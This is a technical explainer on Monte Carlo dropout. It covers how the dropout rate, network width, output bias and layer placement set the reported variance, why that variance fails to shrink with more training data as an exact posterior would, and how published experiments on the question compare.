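# Tuning the dropout rate so that Monte Carlo dropout matches epistemic uncertainty

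## Monte Carlo dropout and the uncertainty it is meant to measure

Monte Carlo dropout is a method for estimating the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. After training, it returns one answer per input, with no indication of how far to trust it. To estimate the uncertainty, the user runs the trained network many times on the same input, switches off a random selection of units each time, and measures the spread of the answers. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) provided the theory for the method, presenting this spread as an approximation to what a Bayesian statistician would report. The method is popular partly because a network already trained with dropout needs no modification.

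The spread of the predictions depends heavily on the dropout rate, which is the probability of switching off a given unit in one pass. The user chooses this rate, often out of habit or to improve accuracy. Before we can ask which rate gives a spread of the right size, we have to define the right size.

### The procedure

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones. They offered little theory for it, and Gal (2016) recalls in his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that they justified it with metaphors from sexual breeding. For every training example, the algorithm draws a new mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per unit. Each entry is independently zero with probability q, the dropout rate. A unit whose entry is zero outputs zero for that example,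 and the weight update that follows uses the same mask.

Dropout is ordinarily active only during training. All K units take part in every prediction, whereas on average only (1 − q)K took part during training, so the network multiplies its weights by 1 − q to keep the signal at the same strength. (Many software packages instead divide by 1 − q during training, which has the same effect.) With dropout off, a given input always produces the same output.

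Monte Carlo dropout leaves the masks on at prediction time:

1. Pass the input through the network with a random mask and record the output ŷ₁.
2. Repeat with new masks until there are T outputs.
3. Take their mean ȳ as the prediction.
4. Take their variance. This is the dropout variance.
5. Add 1/τ, the variance of the noise that the model assumes in the outcomes. The symbol τ is the noise precision.

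In one line, Gal and Ghahramani's predictive variance is

predictive variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ (ŷₜ − ȳ)²

Suppose a network estimates the length of a rod, and five passes give 9.2, 10.4, 10.1, 9.5 and 10.8 mm. The mean is 10.0 mm and the dropout variance is 0.34 mm². If the instrument has a noise variance of 1 mm², the predictive variance is 1.34 mm².

Five passes are too few to estimate the variance reliably. When the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the relative error of the estimate is about √(2/T), where T is the number of passes. This is 20 per cent for 50 passes and 8 per cent for 300, the number that Verdoja and Kyrki (2021) used for their small non-linear networks in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*. Extra passes reduce only this sampling error. T is unrelated to n, the number of training examples, and if the dropout rate is unsuitable, even a million passes will give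 a very precise estimate of a variance that is the wrong size.

When predicting for many inputs at once, the user can apply one dropout mask to all of them or sample a new mask for each. In a post about the thesis, Gal explained that using one mask amounts to drawing a single function, and gives smooth curves when plotted. Sampling a new mask for each input gives jagged plots but better estimates of the mean and variance, which are the quantities that matter here.

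### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The dropout term in the predictive variance is supposed to capture epistemic uncertainty, while the 1/τ term covers aleatoric uncertainty. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) describe epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about which model best explains the data, and note that it shrinks with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcomes themselves, such as measurement error, and more data do not remove it.

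Measuring a rod shows the difference between epistemic uncertainty and noise. Suppose we average n readings, each equal to the true length plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. With no prior information about the rod, the epistemic variance is the variance of this average around the true length, σ²/n. The next single reading will still vary around the true length with variance σ². If σ = 1 mm, a hundred readings reduce the epistemic variance to 0.01 mm² and ten thousand reduce it to 0.0001 mm², while the noise variance stays at 1 mm². A forecast of the next reading should include both variances, for a total of σ² + σ²/n.

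If the network had learned from a hundred readings and its dropout variance stayed at 0.34 over many passes, its epistemic estimate would be 34 times the correct 0.01. Its predictive variance of 1.34 would exceed the correct 1.01 by only a third, because both totals include the same noise term. Anyone who checks only the total can therefore miss a gross error in the epistemic term, which is the term that matters for many uses of the method.

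### What "true" epistemic uncertainty can mean

σ²/n is a special case of a posterior variance. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over a model's parameters before any data are observed. It then weights each parameter setting by how probable the observed data are under that setting, which gives the posterior distribution. Each setting drawn from the posterior gives a prediction, and the epistemic uncertainty is the variance of these predictions before any noise is added.

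In linear models this is a matter of algebra. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact result: with inputs X, noise variance σ² and a Gaussian prior of variance v on each weight, the posterior covariance of the weights is

(XᵀX/σ² + I/v)⁻¹

For the rod, X is a column of n ones, and the expression for the epistemic variance reduces to 1/(n/σ² + 1/v). With a very vague prior, v is very large and the variance is approximately σ²/n. With σ² = v = 1, the variance is 1/(n + 1). After four readings this is 0.20, compared with 0.25 under the vague prior, and after a hundred readings the two agree to within one per cent. *Deep Insights*, the chapter of Gal's thesis that compares dropout with an exact posterior, uses this unit-variance case.

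The "true" epistemic uncertainty is defined relative to a stated model and prior. Ten thousand readings from a ruler printed one millimetre short will give a tiny posterior variance around the wrong length, even though the arithmetic is correct. The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the model. If the rod being measured expands in the heat, a model without temperature has to treat the resulting scatter as noise, while a model that includes temperature can learn to explain it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention.

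The problem is harder for deep networks, because their posterior is intractable in all but the simplest cases. The best available substitute is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method whose draws approach the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. It requires a lot of computation, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations requiring less often differ substantially from it. Without such a reference, the size of a dropout variance is hard to judge. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, with dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2. They plotted one network's uncertainty band at two standard deviations and, for visualisation, that of a network with a different type of unit at eight. The exact posteriors would differ too, because the type of unit is part of the model, but the plots alone don't show which band has the right width.

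The matching rate is the dropout rate at which the dropout variance equals the posterior variance of the prediction. One can solve for this rate in a linear model, but in a deep network one can only estimate it or tune the dropout rate against a substitute for the posterior variance.

### Dropout training as approximate inference

Gal and Ghahramani's reason for expecting the dropout variance to resemble a posterior variance at all comes from variational inference. This technique replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a family of simpler distributions. Closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior directly. For a given model and dataset, though, it falls by exactly as much as another quantity rises, the evidence lower bound:

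evidence lower bound = expected log likelihood of the data − divergence from the prior

The expected log likelihood is high when the distribution gives high probability to weights that explain the training data. The other term is a penalty that grows as the distribution moves away from the prior.

Dropout fits this mould because switching a unit off has the same effect as setting every weight that leads out of it to zero. If M holds the trained weights, each random mask yields a copy of M with some entries blanked out. K units allow 2ᴷ masks, and the rate q gives each of them a probability, so the masks define a distribution over weights. Estimating the expected log likelihood with one random mask per example gives the usual training error of a dropout network, up to a constant factor. For a Gaussian prior with variance 1/l² on each weight, the divergence comes out, layer by layer and up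 to a constant, as approximately

(1 − q)(l²/2)‖M‖² − K·H(q), where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

The symbol ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A penalty on that sum is what practitioners call weight decay, and they commonly add it to the training loss, multiplied by a constant λ, to keep weights small. The term H(q) does not involve the weights, so training at a fixed rate can ignore it. The two objectives then coincide when

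λ = (1 − q)l²/(2nτ)

On this reading, anyone who trains a network with dropout and weight decay is already doing approximate Bayesian inference, whether or not they know it. The formula also implies that doubling the data while keeping λ, l and q fixed doubles the noise variance 1/τ that the model assumes.

Training here optimises M but not q. A run at q = 0.5 finds good weights for masks with q = 0.5 but doesn't compare them with what q = 0.1 would have given. The theory doesn't require q to be fixed, as *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) points out. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) derives the same equivalence more simply, without the deep Gaussian processes (layered probability distributions over functions) that Gal and Ghahramani used. It concludes that the rate sets the amount of uncertainty in advance, so users should be wary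 of trusting that amount too far.

The equivalence also has a technical weakness, because the divergence between the distribution produced by the masks and a continuous posterior is not properly defined. The masks give all their probability to a finite set of weight settings, while a continuous posterior gives any finite set zero probability. *Variational Bayesian dropout*, by Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, lists this among several flaws in the variational interpretation, of which Ghahramani was one of the two originators. *Deep Insights* describes a repair that blurs each setting into a narrow Gaussian, but the lower bound becomes looser as the Gaussians narrow. A prior restricted to the numbers a computer can represent avoids that problem and leaves the weight updates unchanged. The correspondence with ordinary training is therefore better supported than the claim that the result is close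 to the posterior, which is the claim needed to justify the size of the variance.

### The dispute

Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that the dropout distribution does not concentrate as data accumulate, although a posterior should. A footnote in Gal's thesis, from September of that year, said that well-calibrated uncertainty requires optimising the dropout probability along with the weights. Gal and colleagues developed this into a full answer in 2017. They called the behaviour at a fixed rate a degeneracy, argued that the rate must adapt to the data and fall to zero as the data grow without limit, and offered a way to learn it during training. Osband and colleagues restated the objection in 2018 as a lemma about duplicated data. They granted that a learned rate improves the approximation in the long run, but saw no guarantee of how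 quickly it would improve or how close it would come to exact inference. Verdoja and Kyrki later corrected Osband's calculation of the optimal weights for his linear network, extended the analysis, and concluded that the user must adjust the rate to match the epistemic uncertainty. By then the two camps disagreed less about the mathematics than about whether "Monte Carlo dropout" meant dropout at a fixed rate, as Osband judged it, or at a rate fitted to the data, as Gal did. Many users still keep to a fixed rate, and *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) says that heavy dependence on it makes the estimates less well calibrated than those of ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks.

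### Notation

Throughout, q is the probability that dropout removes a given unit, K the number of units, n the number of training examples and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Notation varies across the literature. Gal and Ghahramani write p for the probability of keeping a unit and N for the number of examples, while *Concrete Dropout* uses p for the probability of dropping a unit. Verdoja and Kyrki use p for keeping and p with a subscript d for dropping, and *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* uses c for keeping. Gal's thesis mostly uses p for dropping, but its chapter *Deep Insights* switches to keeping for its linear analysis and says so in a footnote. The thesis also gives the scaling factor at prediction time as 1/(1 − p), but that factor belongs in training. In other work, σ often denotes a network's non-linear function, and papers on variational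 inference write q(·) for the approximating distribution.

Confusing the dropout rate with the probability of keeping a unit can go unnoticed, because the product q(1 − q), which appears in many variance formulas, is the same for both. But the mistake changes the result of Gal and Ghahramani's expression for the noise precision, τ = pl²/(2Nλ), where p is the probability of keeping a unit. At a dropout rate of 0.2, p is 0.8, and a reader who enters 0.2 instead gets a noise variance four times too large.

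## How the dropout rate sets the size of the reported variance

The dropout variance after training has an exact formula for a network with a single linear layer. Osband used this network in his 2016 objection, and Verdoja and Kyrki later worked out the correct solution. The network is too simple for practical use, but the formula includes the main factors that affect the size of the variance and helps explain why experiments on larger networks disagree about how much the dropout rate matters.

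### A network with one linear layer

The network has K weights and no input. Its output in one pass is the sum of the weights that survive the mask:

f = d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + … + d_K w_K

Each dₖ is 1 with probability 1 − q and 0 with probability q. Training minimises the squared error against a set of targets with mean ȳ, so the network only has to learn ȳ, which is like estimating the length of a rod from repeated readings.

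Each term dₖwₖ has mean (1 − q)wₖ and variance q(1 − q)wₖ². Since the terms are independent, we can add these up:

mean of f = (1 − q) Σ wₖ

variance of f = q(1 − q) Σ wₖ²

The expected squared distance between the output and ȳ is the variance plus the squared error of the mean:

E[(f − ȳ)²] = q(1 − q) Σ wₖ² + ((1 − q) Σ wₖ − ȳ)²

The dropout variance is therefore part of what training tries to reduce. For any given sum of the weights, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so dropout pushes the network to spread the output evenly over its units. Verdoja and Kyrki assume this equality at the outset. If w is the common value, setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

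2wKq(1 − q) + 2K(1 − q)(K(1 − q)w − ȳ) = 0

Dividing by 2K(1 − q) leaves wq + K(1 − q)w = ȳ, and so

w = ȳ / (K(1 − q) + q)

Putting this weight into the expression for the variance gives

dropout variance = Kq(1 − q)ȳ² / (K(1 − q) + q)² ≈ (ȳ²/K) · q/(1 − q)

The approximation ignores the standalone q in the denominator, which has little effect when K(1 − q) is large. Software that divides by 1 − q during training gives the same variance, because its learned weights are smaller by exactly that factor.

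With K = 500 and ȳ = 10, the formula gives a dropout variance of 0.050 at q = 0.2 and 0.199 at q = 0.5. The mean output falls slightly short of the target, at 9.995 and 9.98, because smaller weights also reduce the variance penalty. Verdoja and Kyrki trained both networks on 3,200 targets and estimated each variance from a million passes. They measured 0.058 and 0.214 on the less noisy of their two datasets. They attribute the excess to sampling noise, but a million passes leave a sampling error of only about 0.14 per cent. A more likely cause is that the trained weights were not quite equal, since any differences among them raise the sum of squares.

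### Rate, width and output

The rate enters the approximate formula through q/(1 − q), the odds of dropping a unit. These odds rise slowly at first and then steeply. With K = 500 and ȳ = 10, the exact formula gives:

| Dropout rate q | Odds q/(1 − q) | Dropout variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.22 |
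| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.086 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.787 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 3.53 | 1.88 |

Someone who moves from 0.1 to 0.5, both ordinary settings, multiplies the variance by nine without learning anything new about the quantity.

Increasing the width K lowers the variance, because random losses average out over more units. At q = 0.2, the dropout variance is about 0.5 for a network with 50 units, 0.05 for one with 500 and 0.005 for one with 5,000. Keeping the variance at 0.05 while widening the network from 500 to 5,000 units would require raising the odds of dropping a unit tenfold, which means increasing the dropout rate from 0.2 to about 0.71. Copying the dropout rate from a network of a different width therefore does not reproduce that network's variance.

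The variance also grows with the square of the predicted value. Suppose one such network learns a temperature of 300 kelvin and another learns the same temperature as 27 degrees Celsius, both with K = 500 and q = 0.2. The standard deviation is about 6.7 degrees in the first network and 0.6 degrees in the second. Moving the zero of the scale does not change how well the data determine the temperature, so a posterior under a vague prior would have the same width in both cases. n and σ determine that width, but neither appears in the formula.

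### When the units do not share the work equally

Real networks have to produce different outputs for different inputs, and their units rarely contribute equally. Suppose that dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, that the software divides by 1 − q, and that unit k contributes cₖ to the output when dropout is off. The prediction with dropout off is then Σ cₖ, and

dropout variance = (q/(1 − q)) Σ cₖ²

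The output's magnitude is a poor guide to the variance when the units' contributions partly cancel. Five hundred contributions of 0.02 add up to 10 and give a variance of 0.05 at q = 0.2. Replacing them with 300 contributions of +0.1 and 200 of −0.1 leaves the sum at 10 but raises the variance to 1.25, which is 25 times as large. In the one-layer network, training would remove such cancellation because cancellation only adds to the error. A network that must fit a complicated function may need it, since the same units have to combine in different ways at different inputs.

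The dropout variance does not always fall in proportion to 1/K when the width K grows. In an untrained network with the usual random starting weights, each squared contribution shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K, so the sum of K of them stays about the same at any width. In *Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020) proved that very wide untrained networks with fixed weights behave under dropout like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values are jointly normal. In networks of finite width, they found correlations between the signals arriving at different units. Correlated fluctuations do not average out as independent ones do, which is another reason not to expect the variance to follow 1/K exactly in a deep network.

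### Non-linear networks and the output bias

Verdoja and Kyrki then trained a small fully connected network with non-linear layers, one input and one output, on 32,000 samples at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5. When they fitted noiseless curves, the uncertainty band was wider at the higher rate, and along each curve it widened where the output was larger. This agrees with the linear formula, although they had removed the bias from the last layer in the networks they show.

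A bias is a constant that the layer adds to its weighted sum, and dropout does not mask it. Its effect was clearest on a dataset where the outputs scattered around 0.5 at every input. Without an output bias, the uncertainty band had the same width everywhere and was wider at the higher dropout rate. Adding an output bias made the band disappear, because training set the weights to zero and the prediction came from the bias alone.

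The algebra shows why. With a bias b, the expected squared distance for the one-layer network becomes

q(1 − q) Σ wₖ² + (b + (1 − q) Σ wₖ − ȳ)²

Setting every weight to zero and b to ȳ makes both terms vanish. The masks then have no effect on the prediction, so the dropout variance is zero at every rate and no choice of q could match a posterior variance. Even with only ten noisy readings, the prediction would appear to have no uncertainty.

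When the target varies with the input, the weights cannot all be zero, but the output bias can still supply the average level, so that the weights only have to produce departures from it. The variance should then grow with distance from that average rather than from zero. The bias would also absorb the 273-degree shift between Celsius and kelvin, as would standardising the targets, which subtracts their mean before training. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, used standardised targets and a dropout rate of 0.15 in a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The dropout variance was fairly constant across the inputs and did not visibly follow the size of the output. Growth with the output is therefore a risk mainly for networks whose weights have to produce large values, and a user can check for it by plotting the variance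 against the prediction.

### Where the dropout layers go

Dropout just before the last linear layer removes each dropped unit's contribution directly from the output. If non-linear layers follow the dropout, a small disturbance from it reaches the output multiplied by the slope of those layers, so it shrinks where they are flat and grows where they are steep. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest that when outputs vary widely, confining dropout to the inner parts of the network could help, because it would weaken the link between the variance and the output. They had seen that link degrade uncertainty estimates in an earlier robotics application. They also cite image segmentation studies in which inner placement improved performance.

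Moving the dropout layers inward makes the size of the variance depend on the slope of the later layers instead of the magnitude of the output. This still does not calibrate the variance, because neither quantity need match the posterior variance. A dropout rate that gives the right variance in one position will generally give the wrong variance in another.

Djupskås and colleagues had different reasons for placing dropout only on the hidden layers. When a network has only a few input features, dropping one can destroy much of the information it needs. They also argue that randomness in the output layer makes the uncertainty harder to interpret.

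The reported variance depends on the number of dropout layers as well as their position. Pim and Pryer (2025), in *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification*, trained networks to predict how much radiation a proton beam deposits at each depth. They held the rate at 0.05 and changed the proportion of layers with dropout. The variance rose all along the depth curve as that proportion increased, as expected if each set of masks adds its own disturbance. We therefore can't tell how much noise a rate of 0.05 adds to a network without knowing how many layers it applies to.

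### Sensitivity to the rate in larger networks

The first large tests measured how well networks performed, not the dropout variance. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues, 2019) compared Monte Carlo dropout with other approximate Bayesian methods on image classifiers that are small by today's standards. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, a dropout rate of 0.1 worked best for every network tested. One of these was LeNet-5, an early and very small image classifier. At a rate of 0.01, it was 10.3 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, which indicates overfitting. At 0.1, the gap was 1.4 points. At 0.2, the network was 7.7 points less accurate on its training images than on new ones, a sign that dropout was preventing it from fitting the training images.

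ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, needed a different rate. Even 0.1 performed badly there, and Osawa and colleagues used 0.05. The best rate did not carry over from one dataset to the other, even with the same network design, ResNet-18. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.166 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where they judged that dropout was adding too much noise. On ImageNet it was 0.012, but only after what they called excessive tuning of the rate. These results show that the choice of rate can greatly affect how well a classifier performs, but they do not measure how much the variance changed.

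In the engineering tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), Nemani, Biggio and colleagues used a function of two inputs, with 800 training points in two separate clusters. They mapped the uncertainty over the whole input plane while varying the dropout rate, the length of training and the size of the network, and called the maps "highly inconsistent". Failed training is an unlikely explanation, because the networks whose training they plot, at rates of 0.05 and 0.2, both converged after about 500 passes through the data and showed no overfitting up to 10,000. They compared the maps only visually, so the tutorial does not give a factor by which the variance changed. *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026) also lists dropout rate, training length and network size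 as influences on its own dropout-based estimates.

In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues varied the rate more systematically. They trained a network on brain scans from 1,466 cases to outline a tumour and predict its grade and two genetic features. They tried rates from 0.2 to 0.6 in steps of 0.05, using the same rate for training and prediction. They measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the predicted probabilities differed between passes, and aleatoric uncertainty by how uncertain the predictions from individual passes were on average. Both generally rose in proportion to the rate. The scans and labels were the same throughout, so the noise in the data cannot have grown. At least in this network, the dropout rate also affected the aleatoric term, which is supposed to measure that noise.

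According to *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), the main criticism of a hand-set dropout rate is that the variance collapses if the rate is too small and the model degrades if it is too large. A rate that gives the right variance might therefore still reduce the model's accuracy.

### Why some studies find that the rate hardly matters

Péron, Calafiura and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN*, reached the opposite conclusion about a system that reconstructs particle paths through a detector. One of its networks scores every candidate link between two detector signals from 0 to 1, according to whether the signals seem to come from the same particle. To save computation, they trained this network once, at a dropout rate of 10 per cent, then sampled from it at rates from 5 to 95 per cent. For links with the same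 average score, the order of magnitude of the uncertainty stayed the same at dropout rates below 30 per cent. They inferred that the choice of rate does not matter and that a low rate is sufficient.

However, their uncertainty is a standard deviation, and the linear formula also predicts that its order of magnitude is stable over that range. In the table above, the standard deviation rises from 0.10 at a rate of 0.05 to 0.29 at 0.3, which is less than a factor of three, while the variance rises eightfold. For the averaged rod readings, whose epistemic variance is σ²/n, an eightfold error in the variance is equivalent to confusing 100 readings with 800. The finding may be enough to tell whether the uncertainty is nearer 0.01 or 0.1, but it does not support the claim that any low rate will give a variance of the right size.

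The scores lie between 0 and 1, which also limits their variance. A score with mean s cannot have a variance above s(1 − s), so a link with an average score of 0.99 has a standard deviation of at most 0.10 at any dropout rate. Most links had scores near 0 or 1. Péron and colleagues also applied dropout only to the inner networks that pass information between neighbouring signals, and further layers turn the result into a score. Changing the rate can also shift a link's average score, so the links that average 0.8 at one rate may not be the same links that average 0.8 at another. Comparing rates at a fixed average score can therefore hide part of the effect on individual links.

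Using one trained network for every rate isolates the effect of the sampling. In the formula (q/(1 − q)) Σ cₖ², changing only the sampling rate changes the odds q/(1 − q) but not the contributions cₖ. Retraining at each rate, as Mosquera Rojas and colleagues did, changes both. Heavier dropout during training encourages the network to spread the contributions more evenly, which lowers the sum of squares and offsets some of the increase in the odds. If the rate is so high that the network underfits, the contributions may change less predictably.

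Training without dropout puts no such pressure on the sum of squares, so it could be almost anything. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) switched dropout on only at prediction time in networks trained this way and compared them with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout on regression problems. The method could compete, but its effectiveness depended strongly on rescaling the uncertainty by a suitable factor.

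Pim and Pryer varied the rate used in training and still found little effect in one of their networks, which predicted the shape of the dose curve. Its variance stayed almost flat up to a dropout rate of about 0.67, although by the linear formula it should have grown almost 40-fold between 0.05 and 0.67. The variance then jumped, and they suggest this was because the network trained poorly once most units were missing. In a second network, which predicted how far the beam travels, the variance rose slightly with the rate and became unstable at very high values.

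The output bias may account for the flat stretch. Both of Pim and Pryer's networks have biases that the dropout masks don't affect, including one for every point on the dose curve. The inputs varied only modestly around their averages, and a separate network handled the range of the beam, so the curves left to learn must have been similar. The biases could then represent most of the average curve, as they represented the constant in Verdoja and Kyrki's experiment. Pim and Pryer also measured the variance at the average input, where the weights would have the least to add. Repeating the test without output biases, or at an input far from the average, would test this explanation.

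## Why the amount and noise of the training data do not set it

The dropout variance of the one-layer network should match σ²/n, but its formula contains neither n nor σ. In 2018, Osband and colleagues used a short lemma to extend the point about n to every architecture. The main objection to the lemma is based on a conflict between one of its premises and the Bayesian derivation of dropout.

### Duplicating the dataset

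Lemma 1 of Osband and colleagues concerns a network with parameters θ, which training chooses to minimise

average over examples and masks of loss(x, y, θ, mask) + R(θ)

R is the regulariser, a penalty such as weight decay. The lemma has four premises:

1. The dropout rate is fixed, so the masks have the same distribution whatever the data.
2. The loss is an average over the examples, not a sum.
3. The regulariser depends on the parameters and not on n.
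4. Training reaches the minimum.

If we duplicate every example in the dataset, the average loss does not change for any θ, and neither does R(θ). The same θ therefore minimises both the old and new objectives. The distribution of the masks is also unchanged, so the outputs have the same distribution as before. This remains true if we repeat every example a thousand times.

An exact posterior narrows as the data are copied, because the model treats each copy as another independent reading. With a vague prior, a thousand copies divide the posterior variance by a thousand. A careful statistician would delete the copies, and Osband and colleagues call the lemma somewhat contrived, but it shows that this kind of training does not account for how many examples went into the average.

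Fresh data do change the trained weights, because new readings change the average loss. But as n grows, the average loss converges to its expected value over all the data the source could produce, so the best weights and the dropout variance converge too. The dropout variance converges to a value above zero unless the best weights make the output insensitive to the masks, whereas a posterior variance would keep shrinking in proportion to 1/n.

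Osband and colleagues illustrated this with a simple regression task and a network with two hidden layers of 20 units. They plotted the mean prediction with bands of one and two standard deviations for varying amounts of data. The dropout distribution did not converge as the data increased. They judged that the bootstrap, which trains several networks on resampled versions of the data, behaved much more reasonably. This visual comparison on one small problem supports the lemma but does not measure the size of the effect.

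### Weight decay that shrinks as the data grow

Premise 3 is the weak one. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the log likelihood is a sum over all n examples, while the divergence from the prior enters only once. Dividing the objective by n turns the sum into an average loss and multiplies the prior term by 1/n, which is where the n in λ = (1 − q)l²/(2nτ) comes from. Someone who duplicates the dataset should therefore halve the weight decay, so training on the duplicated dataset is no longer the same problem as training on the original. On this view, the user in Lemma 1 has applied the method wrongly.

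The objection can go further, because the assumed noise variance 1/τ doubles along with n if λ, l and q stay constant. For repeated readings of a rod under a vague prior, the posterior variance in that model is (1/τ)/n, so duplicating the data leaves it unchanged. An unchanged dropout distribution would then be correct for the model that the user has unwittingly adopted. So Lemma 1 does not by itself show that dropout departs from a posterior. The question is whether the dropout variance shrinks when the user does scale the weight decay by 1/n.

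In the one-layer network, it does not. The average squared error over the readings splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f)² = (f − ȳ)² + s²

Here s² is the scatter of the readings around their own mean. Training cannot change it, which is why the noise has no effect on the best weights. Adding weight decay, and giving all K weights the common value w, turns the objective into

Kq(1 − q)w² + (K(1 − q)w − ȳ)² + λKw² + s²

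Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by 2K(1 − q) gives

qw + K(1 − q)w − ȳ + λw/(1 − q) = 0

and so

w = ȳ / (K(1 − q) + q + λ/(1 − q))

Osband and colleagues print the last term of the denominator as λ/K, which is an error, as can be seen from a network with a single unit. Its output is w with probability 1 − q and zero otherwise, so the objective is (1 − q)(w − ȳ)² + qȳ² + λw² plus a constant, which is minimized at w = ȳ/(1 + λ/(1 − q)). The printed term would give ȳ/(1 + λ), which is right only when there is no dropout. The linear regression solution in *Deep Insights* also agrees with λ/(1 − q). The error does not affect their conclusion, because λ changes only the weight.

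Gal and Ghahramani's λ is for a loss of half the squared error. For the full squared error used here, it doubles to (1 − q)l²/(nτ), and the last term of the denominator becomes l²σ²/n if the noise level in the model is correct. Take K = 500, ȳ = 10, q = 0.2 and l = σ = 1. The denominator is 400.3 with ten readings and 400.2 with an unlimited number. The dropout variance therefore rises by about 0.05 per cent, from 0.04993 to 0.04995, while the posterior variance falls from 0.1 to zero. The dropout variance rises because more data weaken the decay, which allows larger weights that fluctuate more under dropout.

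A different schedule for λ would not help. The mean output is K(1 − q)w and its standard deviation is w√(Kq(1 − q)), so w cancels from their ratio:

standard deviation / mean = √(q / ((1 − q)K))

With K = 500 and q = 0.2, the standard deviation is always 2.2 per cent of the mean. After 3,200 readings with σ = 1, the correct standard deviation is 0.018. Weight decay could produce that value only by shrinking the prediction from 10 to 0.79. Osband and colleagues point out that a posterior should ordinarily approach the true mean while its standard deviation goes to zero. The fixed ratio makes this impossible unless the mean is zero.

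The same thing happens in linear regression with any number of inputs. For unit noise and a unit prior, the weights in *Deep Insights* are, in the present notation,

m = ((1 − q)Σ + qΛ + I/n)⁻¹ XᵀY/n

where Σ is XᵀX/n and Λ is the diagonal part of Σ. The prior contributes only I/n, which vanishes as the data grow, and everything else settles to a limit. The dropout variance at an input x is q(1 − q) Σ xᵢ²mᵢ², so it also settles, generally above zero. The exact posterior variance xᵀ(XᵀX + I)⁻¹x goes to zero as long as the data keep adding information about every weight.

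The originators of the method accept this. *Deep Insights* shows that the approximate posterior collapses to a point in the limit of unlimited data only because the optimal dropout rate falls to zero. Gal and colleagues similarly explain that, at a fixed rate, a deep network can lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights. Removing the uncertainty entirely would require setting the weights to zero, which would leave the network unable to explain the data, so training settles on a compromise. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) also attributes the approximate posterior's failure to concentrate to the fixed rate, along with the fixed variance of the components of the approximating distribution.

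In a deep network, biases and non-linear layers break the strict proportion between mean and standard deviation, so the size of weight decay's effect has to be measured. But decay that scales as 1/n has less effect as n grows, so it cannot keep shrinking the variance towards zero in a large dataset.

### How the data can still lower the variance

The dropout variance still depends on the training data because, as in the one-layer network, squared-error training penalises it at every training input. Training applies no direct penalty elsewhere. In the linear case of *Deep Insights*, the penalty is the explicit term q(1 − q)mᵀdiag(XᵀX)m, which comes from the likelihood, not the prior.

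This term and the penalty for a wrong mean both grow in proportion to the number of readings, n, so the balance between them does not depend on n. Training can do little to reduce the fluctuations in the one-layer network without changing the prediction, because the same weights produce both. A deeper network can reduce them in other ways, such as by sending the signal through a part of a later layer where the output barely changes with the input.

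In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) generated twenty noisy points from a wavy function, leaving a gap in the inputs between 0.6 and 0.8. The dropout uncertainty fell to almost zero in the regions with data. They first suspected their implementation and tried altering the dropout scheme, but later decided that the result was to be expected, since squared-error training draws every dropout sample towards the mean of the noisy outcomes. Twenty points do not determine a wavy function that precisely, so although the variance in this case reflected where the data were, it did not reflect how few points there were.

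The best evidence that more data can lower the variance at a fixed rate comes from a much larger network. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect eight findings in chest X-rays, with a fixed dropout rate of 0.1. They trained it ten times, on nested subsets ranging from about 138 to 137,593 images, and measured the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities over 30 passes on 34,860 other images. More training data lowered the average standard deviation at every stage of training, and the ordering held for each finding.

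Lemma 1 does not rule this out, because the larger subsets contained new images rather than copies. It is still more than one would expect from the linear formula. At least two explanations don't require the dropout variance to behave like a posterior variance.

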